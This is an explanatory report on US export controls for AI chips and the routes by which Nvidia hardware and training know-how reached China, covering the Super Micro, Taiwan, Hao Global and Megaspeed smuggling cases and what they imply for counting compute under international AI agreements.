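# How US chips and AI training know-how reached China, and what this means for international agreements on AI

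## What the United States restricts, and what large-scale training needs

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China. AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. The best known come from Nvidia, a Californian company that designs its chips in the United States and has most of them made in Taiwan. Chinese laboratories have still continued to train strong models, using Chinese chips, lawfully bought American chips, smuggled American chips, and machines rented in other countries. US agencies also accuse them of copying the answers of American models.

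How much reached China by each route matters beyond trade policy. Any agreement between countries to limit AI training depends on each side knowing how much computing power the other has and how it is used, but no official count includes smuggled chips.

### What a training run consumes

A language model consists of parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training sets these numbers. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. When a company later runs the model for users, the parameters stay fixed and the chips only compute answers. Both training and running a model consist mainly of multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and an AI chip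 does many thousands of these calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few.

The size of a training run is the total number of such operations:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is what a chip would reach if it never had to wait for data. Utilisation is the share of that speed that a training run achieves, often 30 to 40 percent. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s running for 60 days (5.2 million seconds) perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6, or about 2 × 10^25 operations.

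A second formula gives the same quantity from the side of the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six in the formula is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out the correction takes about four more operations. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations, which the 10,000 chips above would finish in a little over 17 days. Many recent models are sparse, meaning that only some of their parameters are active for any one token, and the formula includes only the active ones. A sparse model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, takes half as many operations to train on the same text as the 100-billion-parameter model.

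An outsider can use the two formulas together to check a developer's account. The second gives the number of operations needed to train a published model, and the first converts that number into chips and weeks. But the formulas cover only the run that produced the model, and leave out failed runs and smaller experiments, which developers seldom publish.

The chips must be linked because no single chip could train a large model. One H100 would need some 1,600 years for the 60-day run, and it could not hold the model in memory. During training, each parameter commonly takes up about 16 bytes, so 100 billion parameters fill 1.6 terabytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The work therefore has to be split among many chips, which must combine their corrections to the model after every step before the next can begin. Slow links leave expensive processors idle. The Washington think tank CNAS said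 in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that training a frontier model at that time required thousands or even tens of thousands of chips, though fewer or older chips could in theory do it more slowly and at greater cost. The biggest clusters have grown a great deal since.

Running a model is easier to split across separate sites than training one, because one user's question does not depend on another's. A few chips can serve a copy of the model in one place, and a few more can serve another copy elsewhere. A company that can get chips only in small lots can therefore still use them to run models, but a large training run is mostly out of its reach. The distinction between training and running a model has become somewhat less clear, because much recent training has the model attempt problems many times and rewards the good attempts. Producing those attempts is the same work as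 running the model.

Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak 8-bit operations per second divided by an H100's. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, counts 400 of the older A100 chips as 126 H100-equivalents. A B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, counts as somewhat more than two. The American company xAI held about 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. The unit ignores memory and the speed of links between chips, which is a real weakness. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 H100-equivalents, but its memory is faster than the H100's, and fast memory matters a lot for running models.

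### The controls from 2022 to 2025

Earlier US measures mostly named particular Chinese companies, especially Huawei. The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to all of China and restricted chips based on their capabilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued them. They covered advanced chips, computers containing them, and the machines for making such chips (BIS, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). They also extended US jurisdiction over certain chips from foreign factories, on the ground that those factories use American technology. Without that extension, an Nvidia chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Shenzhen could have escaped the controls.

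The United States justifies its chip restrictions on military grounds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also says that China wants the chips in order to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

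China's government argues that the United States defines national security too broadly in order to hold back a competitor, and that the controls harm companies in both countries and their shared supply chains. In December 2022, it opened a dispute over the controls at the World Trade Organization.

The 2022 rules restricted a chip only if it reached both of two thresholds, one for arithmetic speed and one for the speed of its links to other chips. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) reports that Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers by reducing the link speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. The new chips did arithmetic for AI work as fast as the chips they replaced. Slower links hamper large training runs, but good engineers can partly work around them.

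In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, announcing the change in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023). The new rules use "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. A summary on the legal news site Mondaq (2023) gives the thresholds. The strictest category covers data-centre chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a "performance density" (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The density test stops a designer from cutting one large chip into several small ones that each pass. A second band covers chips below those thresholds that score at least 2,400 with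 a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. For these, an exporter might only have to notify the government.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which scores about 2,370 with a density of about 2.9, just outside both halves of the lower band. The company had again designed a chip to fall below the published thresholds, as the rules allowed.

Two other changes in 2023 matter in nearly every case of diversion, the sending of controlled goods to a destination or user other than the declared one. BIS began to require a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer is located. It also extended the licence requirement to about forty countries through which chips might pass. Malaysia and Singapore were not among them, so a seller could ship H100s there without a licence as long as the buyer was not Chinese-owned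 and the chips stayed there.

The Biden administration tried to close that gap in its last week. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended licensing worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the first tier, made up of the United States and 18 partner countries, would have been free of licensing. The second, which covered most other countries, would have faced caps on the computing power they could import. For the third, which included China and Russia, BIS would have refused licenses by default. The rule would also have restricted Chinese use of computing power outside China and the United States, and put export controls on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most powerful closed American models, those trained with 10^26 operations or more.

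Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) attributes the decision to the burden on American companies and the offence to dozens of countries in the second tier. BIS promised a replacement, which took eighteen months to arrive. The older rules stayed in force meanwhile, but the withdrawal created doubt about whether Chinese subsidiaries abroad still needed licences for advanced chips. BIS had to confirm in May 2026 that they did, as the law firm Crowell & Moring reported in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

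The same administration had already tightened controls elsewhere on 9 April 2025, when it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China now required a licence. This time the government notified the company directly instead of publishing a new threshold that the next chip could be designed to stay below. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter (NVIDIA, 2025). The government relented over the summer, and since January 2026 it has considered licences for the much stronger H200 case by case.

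### Four routes and their legal status

American chips and methods have reached Chinese laboratories through illegal shipments, licensed or otherwise permitted sales, remote access, and the copying of know-how. These routes have very different legal status, which also differs between American and Chinese law.

Unlawful shipment means sending controlled chips to China, or to a Chinese-owned buyer elsewhere, without the licence that US rules require. The rules still apply after the chips leave the United States, so a Malaysian company that re-exports an Nvidia server to China without a licence breaks the same rules as a Californian company that ships one there. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation is a crime with a maximum sentence of twenty years in prison. Civil fines can reach twice the value of the transaction. Applied Materials, an American maker of chipmaking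 machines, agreed to pay that maximum in February 2026, about $252 million on $126 million of goods, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. Countries that the chips pass through may have their own offences, such as fraud if a buyer lies to the supplier about who will use the servers.

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, Epoch AI notes, even when the sale violates American rules, so the trade has been fairly open. A July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation, cited by Epoch AI, found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, 25 of whom talked to the reporters. American prosecutors can charge a broker in Shenzhen, but an arrest is unlikely unless the broker travels, and the Chinese police have no offence to investigate. Enforcement is therefore limited almost entirely to the part of the chips' journey outside China.

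A licensed sale is legal under US law if the buyer and the use are the ones the seller declared. The same goes for sales of chips that fell below the thresholds at the time, such as the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. A Chinese laboratory with thousands of American chips has not necessarily done anything wrong, and the date of purchase often determines whether the sale was legal.

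With remote access, a Chinese customer uses chips over a network while they stay in a data centre in another country. For years this was the largest gap in the controls. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not buy H100s without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian data centre, because the rules governed where chips went and who acquired them, and renting transferred no chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes Chinese firms doing this in Southeast Asia and elsewhere. In May 2025 BIS warned that supplying chips to data centres that train models for Chinese-headquartered companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). Renting for ordinary commercial training nevertheless remained generally lawful, so accounts of Chinese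 companies "evading" export controls through foreign data centres in this period usually describe legal conduct. That changed on 19 November 2026, when a new rule began to require licences for data centres that rent out chips on a large scale.

Copied know-how involves no chips, and much of it travels lawfully through published research and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. The dispute is over distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The chip controls do not cover distillation. The January 2025 control on model weights would not have covered it either, because it applied to a model's parameters and not its outputs. BIS formally removed that control in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The main barrier is contractual, since the leading American companies'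 terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs, and a laboratory that does so is in breach. It is much less clear whether the laboratory also commits an offence under American trade-secret or computer-fraud law, which probably depends on how it got access.

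## The Super Micro case: servers smuggled through Southeast Asia

The most detailed public account of chip smuggling comes from the prosecution of three men connected with Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a Californian company. It builds Nvidia's chips into servers, the rack-mounted computers that fill data centres. A server for AI work usually holds eight chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged the men with diverting servers to China through a front buyer in Southeast Asia. The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) reports that the buyer spent about $2.5 billion at Super Micro in 2024 and 2025, or 5% of the company's revenue in that period.

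Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a sales manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a broker and "fixer".

### The route to China

The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the route alleged by prosecutors. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the charges, to order servers in the company's name. Super Micro often assembled these servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan. The servers then went to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants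 and the brokers allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to agree on quantities and Chinese delivery addresses.

Every leg of the route except the last could pass for ordinary trade, so the defendants mainly had to convince Super Micro's staff that Company-1 would keep the servers. Prosecutors say the defendants did this with false documents and messages. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, and the last leg needed a US licence that nobody had.

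The $2.5 billion is the value of what Company-1 bought. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of American-assembled servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. They give no figure for the whole scheme, describing the quantities only as massive. The timing of the $510 million in shipments may be linked to the AI Diffusion Rule, which companies then still expected to restrict shipments to Southeast Asia from 15 May.

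### What Sun admitted and Liaw denies

The indictment's claims were only allegations for seven months, until Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan to four counts on 8 October 2026. The counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods out of the United States, defraud the country and obstruct justice, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. The obstruction count was not among the March charges. Sun made a deal with prosecutors and will be sentenced in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

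Sun's part in a conspiracy to send servers to China is therefore no longer in dispute. But his plea does not prove the case against Liaw, or show how many of the servers arrived or who received them.

Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial was due to start in November 2026, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer revealed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, a demand for documents in a criminal investigation. The lawyer argued that the company's response could contain material for the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges and had still not appeared in court by October.

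Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro itself. In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company said the alleged conduct broke its policies, and its chief executive later called the company a victim. In August 2026, an investigation led by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers had known of the scheme. The company disciplined or dismissed several people in sales, technical support and business development.

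That finding deserves some caution. The word "current" excludes the most important person, Liaw, who was a senior manager until his arrest. *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* (Gerut, 2026) points out that an earlier internal review in 2024 examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the alleged scheme was already running.

### The reported buyers

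Reports that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, received some of the servers are based on a Bloomberg article of 8 May 2026, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. According to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, Bloomberg identified Company-1 as OBON Corp, a Bangkok firm linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and described Alibaba as one of the end customers. The published charges name neither company.

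Alibaba told Reuters that it has no business ties with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers in the indictment, and that its data centres have never used banned Nvidia chips. Taken literally, the denial does not rule out Alibaba using banned chips in data centres that belong to someone else. But no public document shows that any of Company-1's servers went to Alibaba. An Alibaba subsidiary also appears in the internal records of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm in a separate smuggling affair (AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026)). That affair has no known connection to the Thai route.

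### Why the inspections failed

As Company-1's orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to a summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. They also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for the servers it was buying.

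For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled warehouse space with thousands of dummy servers, non-working replicas of machines that were already in China or on their way there. One auditor did not inspect the dummies and was instead elsewhere, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, while Sun sent photos and videos of them (Scannell, *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion*, citing the indictment).

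TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* recounts that BIS later told Super Micro that Company-1 was diverting its orders to China. More checks followed, including a visit by a Commerce Department officer in December 2025. Before the visit, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes, while surveillance cameras filmed them. Prosecutors say Sun then lied to the officer about the servers supposedly in storage. BIS eventually put a hold on Company-1's shipments, but by then the company had been buying for well over a year.

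Dummy servers could pass inspection because the checks mostly established that boxes with the right numbers were in the right building. An inspector who switched on a few randomly chosen servers would probably have exposed the replicas within minutes. The inspectors also had reasons not to find anything, since Super Micro earned money on every sale and its sales executives could press for the release of held shipments. The buyer knew when visitors were coming. Even an honest and thorough inspection only establishes where a server is on one day, which is one argument for chips that report their own location.

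A case in Taiwan followed a similar pattern, although the goods and most of the people were different. On 24 August 2026 prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people over the sale of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip. The accused include staff of both Nvidia and Super Micro, according to Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*. (Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counted eight.)

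Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary sold B300 servers only to approved buyers who promised not to re-export them, and an order of eight or more triggered a site inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* describes how Flying Tiger Tech, a trading firm, allegedly evaded these controls. The firm said it would install all 130 servers in Taiwan, and it provided a price quotation for data-centre space instead of a lease. The inspectors who visited the site in September 2025 found a working data centre and raised no objection, although it had nowhere near enough racks, power or network capacity for 130 such servers. An Nvidia sales manager told headquarters that the inspection was complete. One Super Micro manager allegedly coached the buyer, and another learned where the servers were going and took a share of the commissions.

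Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China: 16 directly, 50 through Indonesia and 8 through Japan and Hong Kong. The scheme failed when the sellers declared the other 56 for Japan and received a routine request for an export permit. An inspection of the site had not stopped it. Nvidia has responded to the Super Micro investigations by tightening its checks on servers, Chen (2026) reported in July in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*.

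BIS depends on sellers' checks because it can visit only a small share of the foreign sites that receive controlled chips. Its capacity has probably shrunk, as The Wire China reports that it has steadily lost staff since the start of 2025. The Wire China also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Trump administration forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's technological progress. American agents have no police powers in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur, and to inspect a site there they need the host government's consent and some cooperation from the buyer.

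US agents can do much more at home than abroad, as they did in the case of Hao Global, a shell company near Houston. In February 2025 BIS agents stopped one of its shipments in Atlanta. After a tip in May, an undercover agent visited a New Jersey warehouse where workers were covering Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". Agents quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them and paid a $1 million ransom into an account the government controlled. But the operation depended on a tip from someone who wasn't paid for it. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours a bill in Congress that would give people more reason to report violations.

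### Other prosecutions

Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* states that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors estimated that only about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Hsu bought the chips from Lenovo, the Chinese-American computer maker, after telling it that they were for customers in the United States and, later, Thailand. Nothing in the court documents suggests that Lenovo knew this was false.

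Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer in Los Angeles County, was arrested on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, with the Chinese government among the buyers (Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). The evidence includes an email in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that 27 servers sent from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur had all been shipped to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China*.

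The Janford Realtor case is much smaller. Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* reports that prosecutors say four people used a company with the name of an estate agency to export hundreds of Nvidia chips. In another case, the US Department of Justice alleges that three people used Thai companies as cover for buyers in China. One of them ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023, 600 of which contained controlled chips.

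| Case | Goods | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Servers with H100, H200 and B200 chips | About $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million allegedly sent to China in spring 2025 | Sun pleaded guilty; Liaw pleaded not guilty, trial in March 2027; Chang at large |
| Earthmade | Servers with A100 and H100 chips | More than $300 million allegedly sent to China | Lui charged in October 2026 |
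| Hao Global | About 7,000 H100 and H200 chips sought | $160 million exported or attempted; about $50 million reached China | Hsu and his company pleaded guilty; two other men pleaded not guilty |
| Janford Realtor | Hundreds of chips, including at least 50 H200s | $2 million to one of the sellers | Four people charged in November 2025 |
| Taiwan | 130 B300 servers, of which 74 allegedly reached China | $21 million profit on the 74 | Nine people charged in August 2026 |

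The profits help explain why people take the risk. The Taiwanese figure is about $287,000 per server, slightly more than Earthmade paid for each of its 27 H100 servers. Sentences can also be far shorter than the 20-year maximum. In June 2026 a court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day for conspiring to illegally export AI chips to China (Clough (2026), in *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

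### What the prosecutions can show about scale

Court cases can set a rough minimum for the number of smuggled chips. Prosecutors say that hardware worth about $860 million reached China in the three largest cases: $510 million through Company-1, $300 million from Earthmade and $50 million from Hao Global. Earthmade's 27 H100 servers cost about $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, $860 million would buy about 24,000 chips. If everything that Company-1 bought went to China, the total would be about 80,000.

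These estimates are only accurate to an order of magnitude. Some of the servers contained B200s, which are faster and cost more, and most of the $860 million is still an allegation. The thousands of dummy servers are consistent with the larger sums, because 2,000 missing servers at Earthmade's price would be worth $560 million.

By the same arithmetic, the servers that allegedly went to China in those few weeks of spring 2025 held the equivalent of about 14,500 H100s. A laboratory that linked them all in one cluster could perform 2 × 10^25 operations in about six weeks. It is unknown whether any laboratory had them all. Prosecutors need to show only that the servers went to China without a licence, not what anyone did with them there.

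Lennart Heim, an independent analyst of AI policy, doubts that schemes like Hao Global's could supply the clusters of 100,000 to a million chips that frontier development now needs. He thinks the chips may go to research institutes or military users, who often need far fewer. Nvidia disputes the military use and says China has more than enough of its own chips for military purposes. It also argues that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense. That argument is plausible for small lots of relabelled circuit boards, but Company-1 allegedly supplied thousands of complete servers.

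Prosecutions cannot give a national total, because nobody knows what share of the smuggling they catch, and American cases mostly miss the brokers who stay in China. Estimates of the total therefore draw on other evidence, such as sales records and market prices.

The cases also come late. Lui's alleged shipments ended in 2024, nearly two years before his arrest, and the Super Micro conspiracy allegedly began around October 2023, about two and a half years before the indictment. The American court cases so far mostly concern H100s and H200s. Only the Taiwanese case involves the B300, and it came to light within months because the sellers applied for a permit.

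## Megaspeed: missing chips and computing rented abroad

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, took less than three years to become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It puts servers in data centres, mostly in Malaysia, and rents out their computing power. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is one of its biggest customers.

American officials suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips went on to China, which would break the same rules as the Super Micro scheme. Chinese companies also appear to have rented Megaspeed chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, which for years was mostly legal. The public evidence is much stronger for the renting than for the smuggling.

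### The gap between imports and installed chips

In December 2025 Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what its data centres contained. According to Cryptopolitan's summary of the investigation, *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), Malaysian and Indonesian customs records listed at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth $4.6 billion, imported between 2023 and November 2025. More than half of them, at least 68,000, were Blackwells, but Nvidia staff who visited the data centres saw only a few thousand.

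That leaves 60,000 or more of them somewhere else. They would amount to about 135,000 H100-equivalents, probably more computing power than everything Company-1 bought in the Super Micro case.

Nvidia says the chips were in storage. One of its officials told Bloomberg that staff had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but the official would not say whether the number of stored chips matched the number missing. In mid-December the company said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and would visit again.

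The missing chips could plausibly be in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when companies still expected the AI Diffusion Rule to restrict sales to Southeast Asia, and chips can be bought faster than data centres can be built. Internal company documents that Reuters reviewed include a May 2025 agreement for 96 megawatts of data-centre capacity in Malaysia and an August proposal for another 100 megawatts, due in 2026 (The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals*). A rack of 72 Blackwells draws about 130 kilowatts, so 68,000 Blackwells need about 125 megawatts before cooling. Megaspeed was therefore planning for enough power to run its missing chips, though much of it would come later. But at the roughly $45,000 per chip in the same documents, 60,000 idle Blackwells would tie up $2.7 billion. Someone would also have to test any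 stored hardware to confirm that it is real, since the Super Micro case involved dummy servers.

The evidence that looks worst for Megaspeed comes from a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. In 2024 Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of this site as its own largest facility, giving its location only as a "specific area". The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* recounts that in November 2026 Bloomberg found Chinese loan filings showing that Shanghai Shuoyao, a firm active there, had pledged a rack of 72 Blackwells as collateral. Another firm at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a Blackwell server and 32 servers with H200s.

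Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the Blackwell rack, traced it to a shipment it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte would not name the customer or say whether Megaspeed buys from it (The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*). Shanghai Shuoyao says it is one of Megaspeed's service providers and that their dealings are ordinary business. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent hardware to Shanghai.

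Kezhan has closer ties to Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang. The Chinese news outlet Caixin reports that she controls the Tokyo firm that owns most of Kezhan, and that 7Road, the games company from which Megaspeed emerged, owns the rest. In May 2025 Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs document described the goods as storage chassis costing $264,108 each, but gave the product code for computing servers. Megaspeed's records list an H100 server at about $245,000, so the shipment may well have contained about 40 H100 servers.

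The AI equipment found in Shanghai so far is small compared with the gap. Reuters found Chinese central bank records showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million in AI equipment to raise money. Much of that equipment was listed at the same site. Even if all of it were Nvidia hardware, it would amount to only 6,000 to 9,000 chips at Megaspeed's prices.

The lack of a paper trail for the rest is weak evidence in Megaspeed's favour, because smugglers rarely declare what they ship. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from trade and corporate records, searched for restricted Nvidia chips diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million, which it considers almost certainly an undercount. Restricted chips did reach a Shanghai site closely linked to Alice Huang, some of them from Malaysia, but it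 isn't publicly known whether any came from Megaspeed or whether the missing tens of thousands followed.

### Inspections and investigations

In September 2024, US officials visited a data centre of Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, and found some of the chips still in boxes. They suspected that the chips might move on to China but had no firm proof, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation.

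Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025, into possible false declarations in server purchases. They questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport. The authorities suspected her of giving inaccurate information to play down her role at the company, but found insufficient evidence that she had committed a crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026). The lack of evidence against her does not settle whether chips went to China, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls and its investigators were looking for offences under Singaporean law. The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that the investigation of Megaspeed would continue.

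The US Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales data by May 2025. In June, Commerce officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department then took the lead. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* takes this timeline from a joint statement by the two departments in November 2026, which confirmed that the investigation is criminal.

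Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but Speedmatrix reportedly received large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight more months. Nvidia has argued that it had the Commerce Department's permission. The internal records are consistent with continued supply. In July 2025 Speedmatrix recorded an $804 million order for 249 Blackwell racks from Aivres, a Californian server maker with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese company on the US trade blacklist. Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through distributors and server makers, so a customer it has dropped may still be able to buy from one of them.

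Megaspeed could also have broken the rules without sending any chips to China, because if it was Chinese-owned, it needed a licence to buy them at all. Megaspeed started in 2015 as 7Road's overseas arm. In March 2023 all its shares went to a British Virgin Islands company bearing Alice Huang's Chinese name, and by that November a Singaporean businessman, James Tan, owned that company's parent. Nvidia says Megaspeed has no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS thinks its ultimate owners may have ties to China, and an employee told the short seller Culper Research that Alice Huang still ran Megaspeed in practice. Short sellers make money when a company's shares fall, so their reports call for some caution.

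On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, five related companies and Alibaba's subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions to its export blacklist, the Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything subject to US export rules, and BIS will normally refuse. Yeni Şafak's *US adds 7 firms, including Alibaba-owned company, to export blacklist* reports that BIS based the listing on a significant risk of diversion. That is a lower standard than proof that diversion took place. Alibaba called the listing of Apex erroneous and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

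The blacklisting came roughly two years after the investigation began, and Congress wants to know why it took so long. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation). The affair matters for enforcement because Nvidia's checks were the main public assurance that Megaspeed's chips were where they should be. House Democrats are also investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's handling of the case, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. US officials reportedly suspect Alice Huang of spying for China, but the attorney general said in November that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion. China calls the allegation groundless.

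### Jensen Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang answered questions under oath from the leaders of two House committees for nearly twelve hours on 1 December 2026. He had denied for years that chips were being diverted. In November 2025 he said Nvidia had investigated every concern and found no diversion, and on 29 October 2026 he said it had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of Nvidia chips and "counted every one". At the hearing, he said he did not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed and did not know why it had stopped selling to the company (CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*).

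Huang was more careful in his prepared statement than in his earlier remarks. He said that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips were diverted to China, but had not specifically said they were Nvidia's (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)). The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the transcript, according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026).

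The October claim may be true, but a count of deployments covers only the chips that Megaspeed installed, and the dispute is about chips it didn't install. Dan Traficonte, who studies US–China technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that a customer could have smuggled chips even if Nvidia had done everything in its power to track them.

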